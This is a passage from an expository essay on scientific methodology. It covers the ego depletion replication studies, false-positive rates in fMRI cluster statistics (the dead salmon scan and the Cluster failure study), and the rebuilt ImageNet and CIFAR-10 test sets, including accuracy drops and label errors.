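This badly damaged the argument that ego depletion must be real because it had survived trim and fill. But PET-PEESE can miss real effects, especially when they vary a lot between studies, so it was not vindicated either. Carter and his co-authors recommended running several methods and asking which conditions were most plausible for the literature at hand. But the two sides disagreed about how much bias the depletion literature contained, and the simulation could not settle that, because it only showed how each method behaved under a given set of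 conditions.

Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) argues that articles which apply many corrections often reach no clear conclusion. It makes more sense to discard a method whose assumptions fail than to count the results of every method. It is better still to use studies that need no correction because the journal agreed in advance to publish the results however they turned out.

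### The 2016 replication and its task

Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised such a study. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same procedure and found d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Hagger had also led the earlier meta-analysis, which found a medium-sized effect.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading proponent, objected that the task had not depleted anyone. In the older version of the task, people cross out every letter *e* on a page until it becomes a habit. They then get a new page and a rule to leave some of the *e*s alone, so they have to resist the habit. The replication used a computer version in which people pressed a button when a word contained an *e* that met certain conditions. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*,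 noted that this version kept the complicated rule but left out the habit-forming step and the hard-to-read text of the original. Following a complicated rule may take concentration without requiring anyone to resist an impulse.

The objection to the task was reasonable, but it came after the result. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if it had worked. Baumeister had also helped choose it, though how much is disputed. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he writes that the organisers rejected all the procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick that ran on a computer. He says he then passed along a task a colleague had found, knowing nothing about it himself, and that the organisers later said he had recommended it.

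Researchers can try to escape this regress with a manipulation check, which asks people how hard they found the first task. Baumeister says that when Dang reanalysed the 2016 data, the people who had become depleted did show the effect. However, the researchers had assigned people to the two tasks at random, and comparing them by how depleted they felt gives up this main advantage of an experiment. Those who felt depleted may have arrived tired, or may find all such tasks difficult.

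### Letting proponents choose the tasks

Vohs then led a study of her own with Brandon Schmeichel, who had also published on depletion. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) drew on a list of tasks that specialists in depletion had proposed as good tests of the theory, rather than copying a single experiment. The laboratories that would run the study rated each task on how well they thought it would work and how practical it was, then picked from the top-rated combinations. As in Many Labs 5, the experts had to commit to their judgments before anyone saw the data.

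Twenty laboratories used the paper version of the letter task, including the step that forms the habit. Their participants then tried to trace three geometric figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the figures were impossible to trace this way, and the researchers measured how long people kept trying and how many sheets they used. The other sixteen laboratories asked people to write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid the letters A and N. Both groups then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

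The organisers also limited their own discretion over the analysis. They registered the hypotheses and the rules for excluding participants, and wrote in advance what they would conclude from each possible result. An independent colleague collected the data and swapped the labels on some columns so that the analysts did not know which held the real outcome. Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data only after the main analysis.

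The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. The planned analysis gave d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The results were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30. The team had chosen 0.30 as a compromise between the 2010 and 2016 figures, so this comparison counts heavily against a medium-sized effect but provides little evidence about a tiny one. Vohs and colleagues published the sentence they had registered for a null result, that depletion is "not as reliable or robust as previously assumed".

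This time it was hard to claim that the first task had been too easy. People in the depletion groups reported much more effort (d = 1.64) and frustration (d = 1.14), and somewhat more fatigue (d = 0.24). The two procedures also differed in a way that is awkward for the theory:

| Procedure | Difference in reported effort (d) | Effect on the second task (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing out letters, then tracing | 0.46 | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24) |
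| Restricted writing, then estimating | 3.09 | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |

The writing task felt much harder than its easy version but had no visible effect on the task that followed. A defender of ego depletion can reply that guessing about watermelons is a poor measure of self-control, and Vohs and colleagues allow for that possibility. A manipulation check tests only the first task. Researchers would also need a positive control, such as people who have gone a night without sleep, to show that the outcome task can detect a loss of self-control at all.

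The rules for excluding people also affected the result. They removed 1,068 participants, or 30%, far more than the team expected, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. The effect also appeared larger among people who reported more fatigue. But the team asked about fatigue after the second task, so people who struggled with it may have remembered the first task as more tiring.

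Vohs and colleagues offered three interpretations of their null result: the effect does not exist, its reliability is still unknown, or it is real but small. Agreeing on the method in advance meant that supporters of the theory were among those reporting the result, and that nobody could plausibly blame hostile replicators for the choice of tasks.

It didn't bind people who had not signed up to it. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the study could not count as evidence for either side. Baumeister calls the results "perfectly mixed" and says an editor made the team bury the successful analysis in an online supplement. The details of that analysis, which used the full sample, are in the supplement, but the article's abstract reports the effect, and the team had registered the other analysis as the main one.

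Agreeing on a method also could not fill a gap in the theory. Vohs and colleagues note that accounts of depletion generally leave open whether the effect depends on the task. As long as they do, failing to find the effect with four tasks doesn't rule out that it occurs with others.

### A small positive result

Dang, Barker and colleagues did find an effect in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Participants first did the Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour it spells. They then did an antisaccade task, which required them to look away from a flash that draws the eyes. The effect was small but significant, at d = 0.10, and the sample size implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The effect rose to 0.16 after the team excluded people who might have responded at random.

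The intervals from the 2016 and 2021 studies overlap almost completely, though people often describe the studies as two failures and a success. The average of the three main results, weighted by precision, is a d of about 0.07 (interval roughly 0.02 to 0.12), a ninth of the 2010 estimate. An experiment with 25 people in each group would detect an effect that small about 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. So even if these brief tasks do deplete people slightly, the early experiments were far too small to have shown it.

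### Forty minutes instead of five

Defenders of ego depletion now rely mainly on longer and more demanding tasks. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review of the theory, describes replicability as "now well established" and recommends stronger manipulations to ensure that people are fatigued. It also presents a revised theory, in which people conserve energy before it runs out.

The newest large study supports them on this point. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave people a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and varied almost not at all between samples. That is about half the 2010 figure but roughly three times 0.10, the largest main result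 from the earlier multi-laboratory studies.

Baumeister thinks this should settle the case. He counts the four multi-laboratory studies as two complete successes and two partial ones, and says that researchers have hardly ever created a depleted state and then failed to see its effects. The 2021 study led by Vohs looks like such a failure, at least by the checks its organisers chose to measure depletion. He can avoid that conclusion only by requiring a deeper kind of depletion than those checks measure.

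Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on depletion and became one of its critics, accepts the new result too. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get, and discloses that he has worked with Dang. But he thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. The original theory said that a few minutes of resisting a biscuit could use up a special resource, and some of its supporters insisted that depletion was not just fatigue. Baumeister and Inzlicht both mention doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on, which Baumeister counts as ego depletion outside the laboratory and Inzlicht counts as tiredness.

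Inzlicht has the stronger argument about the older research. Evidence that 40 minutes of hard work impairs self-control doesn't show that five minutes does, and most of the old findings about shopping, prejudice and decision-making came from brief tasks. He says researchers will have to retest those claims from scratch, with about 320 people in each study if they use the new method.

The long task could lower performance on the next task without draining self-control in particular. People who have stared at a screen for 40 minutes may be bored or less willing to try, which could cause a similar drop. If the effect is specific to self-control, it should be larger after a long task that requires people to resist impulses than after an equally long and tiring task that doesn't.

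## Brain imaging: testing the statistics on data with no signal

Nobody could check the competing corrections for ego depletion against the true effect. Researchers who map brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also disagreed about their statistics, but they could test them by running the standard software on scans of people who had not done any task. Any apparent response to a task in those scans would be false.

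### From a scan to a map of activity

An fMRI scanner records an image of the whole brain every two or three seconds. The signal depends on the oxygen in the blood, which changes when nearby nerve cells become more active. Researchers divide the image into voxels, small boxes about three millimetres on each side. In each voxel they measure how closely the signal follows the timing of a task, allowing for the delay in blood flow. They also align everyone's brain to a common template and blur the images slightly to reduce noise. They then run a statistical test in every voxel across the whole group, and published brain images show the voxels that passed as coloured patches.

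A brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels at that resolution, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If the task has no effect and researchers count a voxel as active when p < 0.05, about 2,500 voxels will pass by chance. About 50 would pass even at p < 0.001, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as the usual standard in early studies. If the tests were independent, at least one false positive would be practically certain.

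Researchers therefore try to limit the chance of any false positive anywhere in the brain, called the family-wise error rate, usually to 5%. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 50,000 tests, a voxel would need p < 0.000001. This is too strict, because neighbouring voxels have similar values, so the tests amount to far fewer independent ones. A method called random field theory uses the smoothness of the image to set a less strict cut-off.

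In voxelwise inference, researchers apply a corrected cut-off to each voxel. In clusterwise inference, they look for groups of adjoining voxels. They first keep every voxel that passes a more lenient cut-off, called the cluster-forming threshold, often p < 0.01 or p < 0.001. They then keep a cluster only if noise alone would produce one at least that large anywhere in the brain less than 5% of the time.

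Loosening the cluster-forming threshold makes clusters larger and merges some of them. In 50,000 voxels of pure noise, about 50 pass a threshold of 0.001 and about 500 pass a threshold of 0.01. Clusterwise inference is better at detecting weak effects that cover a wide area, but it is less precise, because a significant cluster shows only that there is activity somewhere inside it, not which voxels are active.

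### The dead salmon

Many researchers used to skip the correction for multiple comparisons. To show the danger, Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead fish. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 without correction.

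A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity appeared active, as did a smaller area in its spinal column. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections, no voxels appeared active, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

The salmon was a negative control that nobody could reasonably dispute, because a dead fish cannot respond to photographs and the uncorrected result therefore had to be false. But a single scan could not show how common false positives are. Bennett and colleagues also counted fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals, and by their figures a total of 347 out of 490 (71%) used a correction. The results in the other 29% were not necessarily wrong, because living people do respond to tasks and a strong response would survive correction. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* quotes Bennett saying the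 aim was to encourage this minority to start correcting.

The salmon scan also could not show that the corrections were accurate, because a method that gives a false positive in 30% of scans would still pass a single test 70% of the time.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the corrections on a much larger scale in *Cluster failure* (2016). They used resting-state scans of 499 people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, who lay in the scanner without doing a task. They invented task timings, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off, and analysed the scans as if people had followed them.

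For each analysis, they drew 20 or 40 people at random. They either tested whether the whole group responded to the imaginary task (a one-sample test) or split the group in two and looked for a difference (a two-sample test). They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how many analyses found anything significant. In all, they ran about three million analyses in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common packages. If a correction works, about 50 of every 1,000 analyses should give a false positive.

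Like Weber's time-shifted records, this negative control used real noise. Earlier checks had relied mainly on simulated noise, and it is very hard to simulate everything a living body adds to a scan.

The results in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015). The typical ranges come from *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a reply by AFNI's developers, who calculated them from the published data.

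| Method | Analyses with a false positive (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Voxelwise | usually 5% or less |
| Clusterwise, cluster-forming threshold 0.001 | mostly 5% to 15% |
| Clusterwise, cluster-forming threshold 0.01 | mostly 15% to 40% |
| No formal correction, p < 0.001 and a cluster of at least 80 mm³ | 50% to 90% |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | about 5% |

The worst clusterwise result was 70%. One option in FSL, called FLAME1, had much lower rates than the other standard methods.

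The uncorrected method in the table is a rule of thumb that required a cluster of at least ten voxels. With two-millimetre voxels, that minimum is 80 cubic millimetres, which the salmon's 81-cubic-millimetre cluster would just have met. Cox and colleagues explain that the rule came from a simulation with much larger voxels, in which ten voxels occupied about 610 cubic millimetres. Researchers who used the rule with two-millimetre voxels therefore accepted clusters as small as about an eighth of that size.

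The permutation test estimates the noise from the data, whereas the other tests require researchers to specify in advance what it looks like. If two groups do not differ, it should not matter who is in which group. The software therefore shuffles people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster found with the original groups counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of those.

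### The shape of the noise

The standard clusterwise methods did rely on an assumption about the noise. Their developers had assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls off with the distance r between them according to a Gaussian curve:

f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²),

where b sets the width. Eklund and colleagues found that the real correlation starts off close to this curve but has a much longer tail. Cox and colleagues fitted it with a mixture of two curves:

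h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c).

With illustrative values of a = 0.7, b = 3.4 mm and c = 10 mm, the Gaussian and the mixture give similar correlations at a distance of 5 mm (0.34 and 0.42), but at 15 mm the Gaussian gives 0.00006 and the mixture gives 0.07. Noise in distant voxels therefore tends to rise and fall together more than the developers had assumed, so chance produces larger clusters, and the packages were setting the minimum cluster size too low. The error matters most with a loose cluster-forming threshold, which produces larger clusters that extend further into the tail of the correlation function.

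The developers had also assumed, wrongly, that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. False clusters appeared most often where it was smoothest, especially in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain.

Eklund and colleagues also found a programming error, about 15 years old, in the AFNI program that calculates the minimum cluster size. The program generates artificial noise, blurs it and rescales it to a standard variance. The blurring treated the space outside the image as zeros, which weakened the noise near the edges and made the rescaling inaccurate. As a result, the calculated minimum size was slightly too small.

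The error in AFNI attracted a lot of attention. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as *Wired*'s "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". But AFNI's developers had fixed the error in May 2015, and it explained little of the high false-positive rate. Cox and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same scans and found that the error had added at most 3 to 5 percentage points to the rate at a threshold of 0.01, and 1 to 2 points at 0.001. SPM and FSL did not contain the error, and their rates were mostly similar to AFNI's.

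### Whether a resting brain is a fair negative control

The psychologist Scott Slotnick objected that resting-state scans aren't null data because a brain at rest is still active. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that the control works as long as this activity is unrelated to the invented timings.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended SPM by making the objection more specific. Eklund's team had used the same timings for everyone, so anything that happened at the same moment in every scan, such as the signal settling down at the start, could match the imaginary task across the whole group. If a one-sample test detected this, the result would not be a false positive. They noted that even the permutation test gave too many positives in some one-sample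 tests, which suggested that the scans contained a real shared signal.

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested this by giving each person different random timings. They also used two imaginary tasks instead of one and left longer rests between events. The false-positive rates hardly changed. Other researchers had found the same long-tailed correlations in scans of phantoms, which are test objects with no brain.

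The objection was partly right about the one-sample tests, though. Especially in the Oulu scans, the team found a signal from a large vein along the top of the brain that happened to line up with the imaginary tasks in many people. They removed such signals with software that recognises artefacts, which they had to retrain for Oulu. With a two-sided test, which looks for decreases as well as increases, the permutation method then gave about 5% false positives at all three sites. The same cleaning did not bring FSL's standard method down to 5%. This is strong evidence that the negative control had been slightly contaminated and that the standard method was also faulty.

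### How much of the literature was affected?

The 2016 paper originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies. That was roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published, and Nichols soon regretted using it. NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on Nichols's blog, roughly calculates a better figure. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusterwise inference, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. In 2018 the team revised the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

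The journal later agreed to print a correction, after first refusing on the grounds that it concerned interpretation, not fact. The new wording referred to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple comparisons, so the problem the salmon illustrated was probably more widespread than the one in *Cluster failure*.

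Not all the findings in the 3,500 papers were false. A strong effect would remain significant under a better test, though a borderline one might not. When Eklund and colleagues reanalysed a real study of how people process words and objects, one cluster went from p = 0.018 with FSL's standard method to p = 0.249 with the permutation test. But *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reports that most of the significant clusters in the same real studies were trustworthy when judged by the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If a study reports twenty clusters and one is false, that counts as a family-wise error, even though 95% of the clusters are real.

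AFNI's developers objected to the emphasis in a letter to the journal (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*). They called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because the 70% figure was the worst of thousands of results, and said that by the same standard the permutation test had a false-positive rate of "up to 40%". They were right that a maximum is a poor summary, but the range they gave as typical at the looser threshold, 15% to 40%, is still three to eight times the intended 5%.

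Flandin and Friston argued that the results supported random field theory. Its formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at strict thresholds, so specialists already expected them to fail at lenient ones. Flandin and Friston repeated one of the two-group analyses at a threshold of 0.001, with voxels close to their original size, and got acceptable error rates. This is a fair defence of the theory, and of SPM, whose default was already 0.001. It doesn't help researchers who relied on FSL, because its default was 0.01 and about 65% of FSL studies used that default.

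### What changed in practice

The developers changed their software fairly quickly. AFNI's team replaced the Gaussian curve with the mixture and added a permutation option. The mixture lowered the error rates but left some above 5%, while the permutation option brought the rates close to 5%. FSL's April 2017 release raised the default cluster-forming threshold to a z-score of 3.1, equivalent to p = 0.001, and let users choose a permutation test for group analyses.

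Researchers were slower to change. In 2014, *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* had recommended a default threshold no looser than 0.001. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers published in 2017. Of these, 95.6% corrected for multiple tests, a clear improvement on the 2008 papers that Bennett and colleagues counted. But of the 270 that used clusterwise inference, 53% had a threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, and only six used a permutation test. Among FSL users, 23% met the 0.001 standard. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, three months after FSL changed its default, so most of the FSL analyses probably used the old one.

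Some later papers still used informal rules. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* covers 225 papers that cited an article recommending lenient thresholds. Of these, 152 cited the article to justify the thresholds they used. Only 30 of the 152 used the thresholds it recommended, and none of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the blurring in the simulation on which the recommendation was based. These figures don't show how common the use of informal rules is, because the survey included only papers that cited the article.

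Statisticians have also kept developing methods that avoid the problem. Threshold-free cluster enhancement combines the evidence from many thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one, and *eTFCE* (2026) presents an exact and faster way to calculate it. Researchers now test new methods on the resting-state scans, much as machine-learning researchers use randomised networks to test explanations of a network's decisions. For example, *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) uses the Oulu scans to check a method for estimating how much of a cluster is really active.

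### Seventy teams and one dataset

A test's 5% error rate holds only if researchers choose the whole analysis before they see the results. Someone who tries five independent analyses of pure noise has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The analyses researchers try in practice overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

fMRI researchers have many such choices. They decide how much to blur the images, how to deal with head movements and how to model the task. Even routine steps can matter. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that results from random field theory depend heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when they align the brains.

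In 2020 the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study reported the results of 70 teams analysing the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the design, in which each team answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* notes that the teams got varying results from the same data.

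The teams could have disagreed even if none of them used a faulty test, because small differences between two sound analyses can put a real effect on opposite sides of the cut-off when it is close to it. Resting-state scans could not show which team was right, because they are only a negative control. The organisers would also have needed a positive control, with known responses in known places.

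One alternative is to combine the analyses. The *Statistical inference* paper does this with the full brain maps from 55 of the teams, assuming that all of their methods were valid. The combined map depends less on any one team's choices, but if most teams made the same mistake, the map would contain it.

Another approach is to find out which choices cause the differences. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) say in *HCP Multi-Pipeline* that the causes are still an open question. They ran 24 typical sequences of analysis steps on scans of 1,080 people and released the results for 1,000 groups of 50, so that other researchers can compare how different choices change the results for the same people.

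## Image recognition: rebuilding the ImageNet test set

An fMRI researcher who chooses an analysis after seeing the results can turn noise into a finding. Image-recognition researchers ran a similar risk for most of the 2010s, because they chose their methods after seeing the results and nearly all used the same few sets of test images. By 2018 some of them suspected that years of rising scores might partly reflect familiarity with those images, and four researchers checked by rebuilding the test sets.

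### The train-test split

Someone who builds an image classifier divides a collection of labelled pictures into a training set and a test set. They can use the training set however they like, but they are supposed to use the test set only to measure accuracy, the share of pictures the model labels correctly. A model that has merely memorised its training pictures will do badly on the test set.

ImageNet, the best-known of these benchmarks, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on another 50,000. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with 10,000 tiny test images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put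 them on the internet.

Testing many models is fairly safe if researchers choose all of them before seeing any scores. For k models and n test images, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

of the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar images. The error is therefore of order √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

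In practice, researchers look at each score before deciding what to try next. If they learn only whether each model beat the last one, there are two possibilities for the second model, four for the third, and about 2ᵏ after k rounds. The guarantee has to cover every model they might have tested, so 2ᵏ replaces k in the formula. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the error can be of order √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) notes that someone can produce errors this large on a test with two classes.

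For example, among 1,000 sets of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set will probably score about 51.6%. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question. The majority answers will score about 60%, though they would still score only 50% on new questions. Levine had used a similar trick to get a six-standard-deviation signal from random numbers.

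Adaptive overfitting occurs when people fit their models to the chance features of one test set. Feldman and Hardt proved that the worst case is milder when there are many classes, which gives ImageNet some protection. Nobody could tell from the theory how much overfitting had happened.

### Building the tests again

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on newly collected test images for CIFAR-10. The researchers then collected new test images for ImageNet and tested more models on both datasets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how closely they followed the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two graduate students stood in for the original student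 labellers. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the labels and gave them almost the same instructions as before. The new ImageNet test set contained 10,000 images.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

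| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance could not explain drops this large, because accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Either the models had overfitted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

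To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the old one. The researchers who built later models had more old scores to learn from, so overfitting should have inflated those models' results most. Later models should then have lost part of their lead over earlier ones on the new images, and the line through the points should have had a slope below 1. The slope was 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so the later models' lead grew.

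This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but a harder test can raise the slope by itself. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images has mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is then

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If every image has difficulty 0, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 93% and 84%. If every image has difficulty 0.5, they score 84% and 69%. The order is the same, but the gap has grown from 9 points to 15, a slope of about 1.6 without any change in overfitting. A slope above 1 could therefore hide a small amount of overfitting that grew over the years. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting might have cost every model about the same number of points, which would not affect the slope at all.

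*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also found little sign of substantial overfitting. It examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly check their progress against a public ranking. One possible reason is that people mostly build on a new model only when it beats the previous best, so they extract much less information from the test set than the voting trick requires. *The ladder mechanism for ML competitions* explains how organisers can get a formal guarantee by committing to such a rule in advance.

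### Why the new images were harder

The Mechanical Turk workers had looked at grids of pictures and picked out the ones that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues called the share of workers who picked an image its selection frequency. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates, and the results depended heavily on which images they kept:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
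|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The main results came from the matched version. They were puzzling because the same workers selected the original images with an average frequency of 0.71, and by that measure the matched images should have been slightly easier.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the problem to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate. Suppose there are two kinds of picture, clear ones that 90% of all workers would pick and unclear ones that 50% would pick. Clear pictures make up 90% of the original test set but only 30% of the Flickr candidates. If eight out of ten workers picked an image from the original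 test set, it is almost certainly clear (about 98%). A Flickr image with the same score has about a 35% chance of being unclear. Both have a measured frequency of 80%, but if thousands more workers judged such images, they would pick the original ones about 89% of the time and the Flickr ones about 76%.

Checking the matched images with the same judgements could not reveal this. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look biased if judged by those ten flips, and flipping them again would show that they are fair.

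They did the equivalent by having 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder after all. These workers were better paid and had better records than the earlier ones, which might have affected the comparison. But the original data showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues made the estimates noisier by repeating the matching with only five workers' judgements per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

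Reweighting the new images to match the new judgements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements still give a noisy estimate, and modelling the remaining noise brought the drop down to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 70% of the original drop therefore came from how the replicators selected images. The rest might come from overfitting or from other differences between the two sets. For instance, the original images had passed screening by two generations of workers, and the new ones by only one.

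The correction also reduced the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Later models no longer appeared to have increased their lead, but this was not evidence of overfitting. If overfitting had not grown, the slope should be about 1 on images of equal difficulty. Even at a slope of 0.92, the low end of the range, only about two of the 26 points of progress between AlexNet and PNASNet would be spurious.

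### Errors in the answer key

Both test sets also relied on labels that were often wrong or incomplete. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) shows a picture labeled "ox" that also contains objects from two other ImageNet classes, a barn and a fence. A model that answers "barn" for this picture gets no credit.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, made a new set of labels that allowed several answers per image. Models that improved on the old labels still tended to improve on the new ones, though the link was weaker than it had been. The best models had begun to agree with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) that the method was partly circular. Beyer's team accepted an original label when six chosen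 models all agreed with it, and human reviewers checked only the rest, so a mistake that all six models shared with the original label would have survived.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 images with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any ImageNet class, and that a third of the images deserved more than one label. Some corrections required research, such as tracing a photo of a supposed Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder.

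Of the ten models tested, the top two and bottom three kept their places under the new labels, but the five in between changed order. Those five were within about two points of each other, so small corrections could reorder them. ImageNet's original labels had favoured models trained on them. Those models gained at most 1.2 points from the corrections, while multimodal language models, which handle both pictures and text, gained five or six. On the single-label images where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 got 46% right and EVA-02, the best model overall, got 36%.

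### Valid rankings and valid scores

A researcher may use a score to find out whether one model is better than another, while a hospital or car maker may use it to find out how often a model will be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes the first use, which reads the score as a direction, from the second, which reads it as an absolute level.

ImageNet proved good for ranking models but poor for predicting their accuracy on other datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But when Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by selecting web images from their captions alone, existing models did much worse on the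 new version. They argue that ImageNet had filled up with stereotypical examples because people chose its pictures by looking at them. Hardt concludes in his essay that benchmarks mainly contribute rankings to science, since accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

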